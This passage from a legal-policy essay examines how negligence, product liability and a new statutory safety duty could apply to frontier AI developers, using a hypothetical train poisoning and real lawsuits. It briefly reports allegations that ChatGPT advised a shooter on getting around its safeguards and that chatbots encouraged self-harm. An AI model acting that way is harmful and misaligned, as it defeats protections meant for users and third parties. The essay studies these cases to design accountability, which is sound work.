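The families would have to prove that the filter would probably have saved the victims. The risk team's estimate that it would stop half of such attacks would not be enough, because the families would need to show a probability above 50%. A precaution can therefore be worth taking under the 1974 Act even if a negligence claim over its absence would fail.

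A filter's success rate in testing can also mislead. Suppose it blocks 70% of dangerous requests, and a user rewords the question after each refusal. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The families would have a stronger case if they could show that the company would have closed the account after the first few refusals.

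According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are evidence that its safeguards often worked, but they also show how persistent one user can be.

The company would also argue that the poisoner could have got the same help from a rival's model. This defence would be strong if a comparable unfiltered model was freely available at the time, and the families would need an expert to test both models. A prosecutor under section 3 would avoid most of these difficulties, because the offence is exposing people to risk.

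The company would hold most of the evidence. Chat logs record the model's responses to the user, and courts have been willing to order their release. In December 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations confidential and had most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* adds that Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards.

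Logs do not show what the company knew when it released the model. The families would need evaluation reports, risk estimates and emails to show that. American claimants can demand such documents before trial, but they often have to survive a motion to dismiss first, which means pleading a convincing case without the documents. The Tumbler Ridge complaints allege that the victims learned of the flagged account only because OpenAI employees leaked the information to The Wall Street Journal.

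### What American courts have ruled so far

Before September 2026, claimants had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users, according to NPR's count in Bond's report. Claimants filed 30 more on a single day that month, all concerning Tumbler Ridge. Courts have so far decided very little about fault.

The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company that made it, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a joint statement with Garcia's lawyer, welcomed the decision.

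The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether anyone had been careless. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. She was also not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Other courts may follow her reasoning but do not have to. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury heard the case.

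*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and even instructed him in self-harm, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they argue in part that ChatGPT was a defective product. If a court agrees, the parents may not have to prove carelessness on that claim.

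The 3 February order in Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together Raine's case and others against OpenAI in California. The National Law Review counts twelve cases. The order covers only how the court will manage the cases and does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

One of the coordinated cases is closer to the poisoning, because the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, and the claimants allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of the mother's estate. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause her case, arguing that it overlapped with the state case, and he refused in April 2026, Daily Journal (2026) reported. The judge wrote that "there is doubt" that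 the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was negligent.

No American court appears to have decided whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger whom a user deliberately harms. The Tumbler Ridge motion could produce such a ruling, as could a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In the Florida suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But the parties may settle first. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable negligence claims settle, which compensates the claimants but leaves other developers without a ruling to follow.

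### The EU's new product liability rules

If the train had been in France, the families might have been able to claim without proving carelessness. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and some other losses caused by defective products. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless the company later modifies it substantially.

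Several of the families' difficulties in negligence would be smaller:

- Anyone the product injures can claim, including a stranger who never used it.
- The manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall because someone else's act also contributed to the harm.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.
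- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The families would still have to establish a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's recitals, that includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of attention. Mass poisoning is plainly unreasonable, and the company would argue that it does not make the product defective, just as a murder does not make a sharp knife defective.

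The families could answer that the public is entitled to expect a commercial chatbot to refuse to help with poison gas, especially if rival products refuse. That is a fair argument about the filter, but courts will have to decide whether the directive covers deliberate crime at all.

A manufacturer has a defence if the defect results from the product's compliance with legal requirements. The defence is meant to protect a company that could not have made its product safer without breaking the law. For example, if a regulation prescribed the exact chemical composition of a fire retardant and that composition turned out to be toxic, the manufacturer should not be liable for the harm.

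A self-set threshold does not seem to qualify, because the developer chose the "High" level and no public authority required it. The developer might reply that SB 53 now obliges it to comply with its framework. But the framework made a filter compulsory at that level without forbidding one below it, so the developer could have used the filter and still complied with both the framework and the statute.

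The company would also struggle to rely on another defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The company's own engineers had identified the danger and built the filter.

Britain has not adopted the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes similar liability for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether software supplied over the internet counts as goods.

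### Prevention, oversight and the ability to pay

Courts normally apply negligence and product liability law after an injury, but they can occasionally act sooner. One did in April 2026 for a woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) include negligence and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep it blocked and to hand over his chat logs within a few days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could name the man and explain the danger, but the passengers on the train could not have asked for such an order because they did not know they were at risk.

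Section 3 of the 1974 Act allows a regulator to act before anyone is hurt, if it applies. But someone would have to examine the model and interpret its test results. HSE is building up its expertise in AI, and its plans for 2026/27 mostly concern machinery, hazardous industries and other workplaces. HSE does not describe any routine inspection of frontier models. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that the only people examining AI safety systems are those who profit from them. Australia's government has promised a dedicated AI regulator to enforce mandatory protections, according to *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement by the country's trade union federation, ACTU.

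Negligence law also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster if it could not afford to pay the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard this as one reason liability can supplement regulation but not replace it. They add that judges sometimes limit a defendant's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would remove that risk. At $10 million for each death, the loss would be $100 billion, so the safeguard prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year and is well worth buying. But a developer with only $20 billion can pay no more than that in compensation, so the safeguard saves it an average of just $20 million a year. A developer that considered only its liability would not buy it.

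## Drafting a general safety duty for frontier AI developers

British courts might decide that the 1974 Act does not cover the release of a model, and American courts might decide that developers owe no duty to strangers whom a user attacks. Legislatures could settle both questions by enacting a general duty for AI developers. California and New York each came close to doing so, and members of Congress discussed several versions in 2026.

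### What California and New York tried

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Another clause would have banned release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm.

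The developer also had to write a safety protocol and follow it, as the later SB 53 requires. But SB 1047 limited what the protocol could prove. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have treated four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
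- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk.

A developer that had kept every promise in its protocol could therefore still have lost because it had promised too little.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because of what it covered. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to strict rules for large models used for basic tasks. Neither objection is an argument against reasonable care as a standard.

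The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, had a shorter rule. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. A developer with excellent procedures would still have broken this rule by releasing a model that was too dangerous. But the Act did not define an unreasonable risk or list factors like California's, so Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity had some merit. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban instead of clarifying it.

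### The federal proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would create a federal duty of care. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

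A second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan, so these terms come from aides and lobbyists.

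Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. President Trump had already said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign the bill.

The main House bill, the Great American AI Act, takes the state laws' approach instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June. Large developers would have to publish and follow their own plans for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards.

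On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on that draft. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a policy software company's summary, the very largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers.

Later proposals focused on liability. Trahan circulated a draft in October to clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm, according to Wu. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had published a model bill in July that would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful.

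Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a different approach in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that federal experts at NIST should set the safety standards and that no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms it meets them.

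| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who would decide how much care is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | A court, with the developer's protocol as one consideration |
| Original RAISE Act | Not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court |
| Senate draft | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Unsettled, with roles for the Commerce Department and federal courts |
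| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a framework | The developer, subject to minimum requirements |
| Cantwell's outline | Meet federal standards and pass an audit before release | NIST |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Pay for any catastrophic harm its model causes | The developer, which pays if it misjudges the risk |

### Whom the duty should protect

Most of these proposals apply only to very large harms. In the earlier example, a poisoner killed 12 train passengers with a model's help. Those deaths would fall outside the original RAISE Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill. It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have covered them, because it referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number.

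A high threshold keeps regulators' attention on disasters and makes it somewhat clearer which risks a developer must study. It also makes a bill easier to pass. But it works badly for a duty meant to prevent harm. When a developer decides whether to add a chemistry filter, nobody knows whether the next attack would kill 12 people or 1,200, and the same filter reduces both risks. A developer could escape the duty by arguing that the most likely attacks are small.

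The 1974 Act protects anyone a business exposes to a material risk, and HSE decides which risks deserve its inspectors' time. A statute for AI could likewise impose a general duty to prevent death and serious injury, and have a regulator give priority to the worst dangers. If lawmakers want a numerical threshold, they could at least add up harms over time. The Future of Life Institute's bill counts deaths over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, so ten poisonings in one year that killed 12 people each would qualify.

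The drafter also has to deal with misuse by other people. The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that few precedents establish who pays for the damage or how careful developers have to be. Stating that the duty covers misuse the developer could reasonably foresee would remove the argument that only the person who misused the model is responsible, though it would leave open whether the developer had done enough.

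Finally, the duty should cover more than a model's release. A model can do damage while its developer is testing it or using it internally, and thieves can steal it before deployment. New York's ban concerned deployment, whereas a British employer's duty covers the whole conduct of its business. The British duty is a better starting point because an AI developer's most capable models may spend months in internal use.

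### Reasonable care, reasonable practicability or strict liability

Suppose a safeguard costs $1.5 million a year and halves a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that a model will cause 1,000 deaths. On average it prevents 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.05 deaths a year. At $13 million per death prevented, in line with the values American agencies use, the benefit is $650,000 a year.

A plain cost-benefit test does not require the safeguard, because it costs about 2.3 times its benefit. The British test with a disproportion factor of 3 does, because the developer would have to accept any cost up to $1.95 million. The answer changes with the probability:

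| Yearly chance of 1,000 deaths without the safeguard | Yearly benefit of the safeguard | Does a plain cost-benefit test require it? | Does a factor of 3 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $65,000 | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $650,000 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $6.5 million | Yes | Yes |

The plain test requires the safeguard once the yearly chance exceeds about 1 in 4,300. Applying a factor of 3 lowers that threshold to 1 in 13,000. The two tests therefore give different results only when the probability falls between those figures, a narrow range compared with the likely error in any estimate.

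The case for reasonable care is mainly practical. American judges and juries already apply it and could draw on a century of decisions to interpret it. It also lets them weigh the good a model does, such as helping chemists find new medicines. SB 1047 at first required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but its sponsor changed this to reasonable care in August 2024 after developers complained that nobody could give such an assurance.

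Reasonable practicability is stricter in two ways. The developer has to spend more on a safeguard than its expected benefit, which gives the public some protection if the developer has underestimated the risk. The developer also cannot weigh the wider benefits of its model against the danger. This restriction would be controversial for a technology whose supporters expect it to cure diseases. But the developer would rarely have to choose between releasing the model and protecting people, since most disputes would be about adding a particular safeguard to a model it would release anyway. Where a safeguard would block a lot of legitimate research, lawmakers could let the regulator count that loss explicitly.

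Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been, so the court would apply neither test. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Deployers, universities and end users would be exempt. Contracts that make smaller companies cover a developer's liability would be void.

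The group's best argument is that strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness using documents that only the developer holds. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which was one of the main difficulties in the poisoning case. The group also compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. A legislature can extend that category without waiting for the courts.

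Under strict liability, as under the plain cost-benefit test, a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy the safeguard in the example. The safeguard would cost $1.5 million but, if courts awarded $13 million for each death, would reduce the developer's expected compensation by only $650,000 a year, so the developer would leave it out and compensate the victims if deaths occurred. In practice it would have even less reason to buy the safeguard, because American awards for wrongful death are often lower than $13 million and a company that goes bankrupt pays only part of what it owes.

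Unlike the other standards, strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even when it had taken every sensible precaution, so the developer would have a reason to delay or abandon a model whose remaining risk was too high. Strict liability would also compensate the victims, whereas a fine under the British Act goes to the state.

These are good reasons to combine strict liability with a preventive duty, and the two are compatible. The Future of Life Institute's bill would leave negligence and product liability claims in place. Congress has considered a milder version in the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face strict liability as well as claims for defective design and failure to warn.

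The Future of Life Institute's bill is less strict about published model weights, the files needed to run a model, than its summary suggests. A developer that publishes them would be liable for harm from later versions of the model only if that harm was reasonably foreseeable, and only for five years. This limit is sensible, since the developer can't control what strangers do to the model. But it would bring back the argument about what the developer should have expected, in the cases where misuse is hardest to stop.

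### Who has to prove what

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, the defendant must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 2002 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that this violated the presumption of innocence. One reason was that the defendant had chosen to run a regulated business and would usually know better than the prosecutor what it could have done.

That reasoning suits AI developers well, because the developer has the test results, knows what each safeguard costs, and has the people who understand both. The Senate negotiators apparently had a similar idea when they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps.

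The main American general safety duty, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, the government must prove that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible precaution would have materially reduced it.

The government managed this in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), after a killer whale pulled a trainer into its pool and killed her. A federal appeals court accepted SeaWorld's detailed safety protocols as evidence that the company recognised the danger, and upheld the finding that the protocols were inadequate. SeaWorld could have kept trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance.

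The court therefore used the company's own rules to help prove the hazard, but did not accept them as the limit of the company's duty. However, killer whales had injured trainers before. If no AI model has yet caused a comparable disaster, a government lawyer might struggle to prove that the hazard was "recognized", particularly if developers avoid writing about it.

Placing the whole burden of proof on the developer is also a problem, because engineers can always think of another test or filter, and no company could prove that each one would cost too much. A fair compromise would require the regulator first to show a material risk and name a precaution the developer left out. The developer would then have to prove that this precaution was not reasonably practicable. In America, this arrangement would be easier to defend in a civil penalty case than in a criminal prosecution.

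The burden of proof would often decide the case in the safeguard example. If neither side can show whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, the side that has to prove the point loses. For rare disasters, who bears the burden may matter more than the choice between reasonable care and reasonable practicability.

### The status of codes and frameworks

Developers need guidance on how to comply. A statute can treat following official guidance as full compliance, as the Online Safety Act does with its codes, or only as evidence of compliance. The Health and Safety Executive's approved codes fall between the two, because following them protects an employer only on the matters they cover.

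The intermediate option suits AI best. It rewards developers for following the guidance without requiring officials to predict every new danger. Cantwell's outline would have NIST write measurable standards and update them regularly, but models can acquire abilities faster than an agency can revise a standard. If passing an audit against the standards were a complete defence, a developer would have no legal reason to act on a danger its own staff discovered before the next revision.

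The developer's framework should have less force than an official code, because no public body has judged it sufficient. SB 1047's phrase "relevant but not conclusive" is a reasonable model. The House approach is riskier. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines. A definition like that determines how demanding the whole law is. If it referred to the levels in the developer's framework, the law would require only that the developer follow its own framework.

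Minimum requirements for frameworks would help only if they were substantive. If every framework merely had to contain thresholds, developers could choose high ones. Requiring every framework to explain why each omitted safeguard would cost too much would give the regulator an explanation to challenge.

### Powers before anyone is hurt

A general duty can prevent harm only if someone can enforce it early. The 1974 Act lets an inspector issue a prohibition notice when an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal does not normally suspend it.

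Safety inspectors sometimes make mistakes. In 2013 they issued a notice prohibiting the use of corroded stairways on a North Sea oil platform, but later tests found the metal strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal could consider those tests and cancel the notice. A power to stop an AI model's release would need a quick appeal in which the company could likewise bring new evidence.

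The August 2024 amendments weakened SB 1047's powers. The largest penalties, which for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, applied only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for the law to focus on deterring disasters instead of enforcing particular precautions in advance. It worried that officials would impose poor rules on a young technology. That is a fair concern about detailed rules, but a weaker one about an order that a court can review.

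Anthropic has more recently sent Congress a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The word "imminent" could make that power to act almost useless against the dangers it is meant to address. In the safeguard example, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths justifies spending far more than $1.5 million, but nobody could show that the deaths were about to happen. The British test, which requires a risk of serious injury, avoids this problem.

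The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

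His power to block training would let the government act before a dangerous model existed, which neither New York's ban nor a power over releases would allow. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to find problems before the model influenced its successor. But officials would still need a test for when training is too risky. A general duty could provide that test, because officials could block training until the developer had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

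David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Established companies do sometimes support rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. The best protection against that is to limit the duty to developers of the most capable models, as nearly all the proposals do, and to keep the companies from writing the test that determines who may proceed.

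Powers to intervene early matter most for models that anyone can download, because no order can retrieve the weights once a company has published them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still add a filter later.

### Preemption and the savings clause

The Senate negotiators would have combined a federal duty with limits on state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must set uniform rules and preempt state law because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the June draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models and leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.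 The draft's preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A single set of safety rules need not affect negligence claims, but careless drafting could remove them. In the catheter case, the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state "requirement", so a ban on additional state requirements barred the claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the statute displaced any state "law or regulation" but had a savings clause, and the Court allowed a claim over a woman's death from a boat's propeller to proceed. A drafter who wants to displace only state statutes should say so plainly and add that the common law is unaffected.

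Even with a savings clause, a court can reject a claim that would obstruct a federal policy, as the airbag case showed. The statute should therefore state that a developer's freedom to choose its own methods does not protect it from a claim that it chose badly.

A broad savings clause can also defeat the aim of having one set of rules. The *Trump America AI Act*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. The law firm commentary *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) notes that the draft would preempt some state laws but let states pass more protective ones, so a company that hoped for uniform rules would gain little. That is a drawback, but without a broad savings clause, injured people would lose claims under existing law in exchange for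 a federal duty that officials may seldom enforce.

### Sample wording

A statute that took the stricter course at most of these points could be short. Its main provisions might read:

1. A frontier AI developer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its training, testing, storage, use and release of models do not expose anyone to a risk of death or serious injury. This includes risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee.
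2. If the regulator shows a material risk and identifies a precaution that the developer left out, the developer must prove that the precaution's cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would have removed.
3. The court must judge the developer's decision on what the developer knew, or ought to have known, at the time.
4. Following an approved code is sufficient on the matters the code covers. Following a framework that any developer wrote is relevant but not conclusive.
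5. The regulator may require a written justification, order improvements or prohibit an activity, subject to a prompt appeal.
6. Nothing in this Act, and no act of compliance with it, limits a claim in negligence or under any other law.

This wording covers injury to people. Lawmakers who are also worried about cyberattacks would need to add damage to critical infrastructure.

### Whether anyone could apply it

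The most technical objection is that nobody can verify the probabilities. Aviation engineers can count failures over millions of flights, but no one has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. In the safeguard example, three competent analysts might estimate the probability at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the developer would prefer the lowest.

However, this uncertainty is not a reason to do nothing. If the developer has no reason to trust one analyst more than another, it can average their estimates, which gives a probability of 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700. At that probability the safeguard is worth $2.4 million a year, so even the plain cost-benefit test requires it. The highest estimate contributes most to the average, so a developer that ignores that estimate without good reason understates the risk.

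The same arithmetic can also be abused to demand too much. An alarming enough guess at the risk would justify almost any expense, so regulators would have to reject far-fetched estimates as firmly as complacent ones. Many disputes should be easier to settle, because the safeguard is cheap or a competitor already uses it.

Another objection is that the duty is too vague. Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Capitol Releases, and a general duty is less clear than a list of required documents. But employers in Britain have worked under a similarly vague duty since 1974, helped by codes and guidance. A developer could also ask the regulator for its view before a release, though the answer should not protect a developer that left out important facts.

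A vague safety duty is more dangerous because juries apply it in hindsight. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who considered the decision in advance thought the city should take the precaution. Among those who learned that a flood had followed, more than half thought the city had been negligent not to take it. A jury that has just heard about 1,000 deaths would be tempted to judge the developer the same way.

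The third provision of the sample wording addresses this bias, but an instruction may not be enough to overcome it. A written record would help more, because a developer that noted its reasons, estimates and costs before release could show how the decision looked at the time. Enforcing the duty before an accident avoids the problem altogether, because the regulator doesn't know the outcome either.

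Critics can also point out that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do. Lawmakers have ways to find staff and money, since the Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers and New York charges large developers for the cost of its new office. A regulator also needs less expertise to review a developer's justification for its decision than to design the safeguards itself. But it must still be able to recognise a bad justification, and government salaries make it hard to recruit people whom developers want to hire. Without such staff, a general duty would mostly be enforced in court after disasters.

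A duty could also make developers less candid by strengthening the incentive negligence law already gives them to write little down. Putting the burden of proof on the developer works against this, because a company with no records would have nothing to prove its case with.

Lawmakers could also protect some candid analysis from use in lawsuits. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of civil trials, but the parties can still use the facts its investigators found. A similar rule could cover the analysis in a developer's report to the regulator, while still letting injured people use the developer's test results and internal emails.

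### When developers' frameworks become good practice

The hardest objection for a drafter is that a "reasonably practicable" test could bring developers' own thresholds back into the legal standard. HSE treats established good practice as the answer to most questions about what is reasonably practicable. Frontier AI has little established practice beyond what developers already do and describe in their frameworks. A court that looked for good practice could therefore measure each developer against the others.

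SB 1047 would have encouraged this. Its third consideration compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so a protocol as lax as everyone else's would have counted as "comparable". If every major developer used a filter only for models at "High", a company could release an unfiltered model just below that level and say it had met the industry standard. *Baker v Quantum* shows how much protection a widely accepted figure can give, since employers there could rely for years on a noise limit that many others used.

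Existing law has two answers. An American court can find that a whole industry has fallen behind, as with the tugs that lacked radios, and HSE can refuse to accept a common practice as good practice. Both depend on a judge or official confident enough to disagree with the whole industry.

A drafter can let developers' safety frameworks count as evidence for requiring a safeguard, but not against it. If one developer uses a safeguard, its framework would be evidence that the safeguard is practicable for others. The fact that no developer uses a safeguard would not be evidence that it is unreasonable. Careful companies would then raise the standard for their competitors without careless ones being able to lower it.

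Under this rule, developers might agree informally not to adopt an expensive safeguard, since the first to adopt it would expose the others to liability. Their industry body gives them regular opportunities to compare policies. Competition law forbids some agreements of that kind, but companies can reach the same result without an agreement by watching one another. The rule would also be unfair to a developer whose model or customers differ greatly from its rival's, unless the developer could explain why the safeguard did not suit it.

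The regulator would therefore need a source of good practice outside the companies. Evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could compare safeguards that developers do not publish. Government laboratories and academic researchers could test precautions that no company has tried. If this work led to an approved code, a court could measure a developer against that code instead of the developers' frameworks. Until then, the regulator would have to argue from the risk and cost of each safeguard, as in the $1.5 million example.
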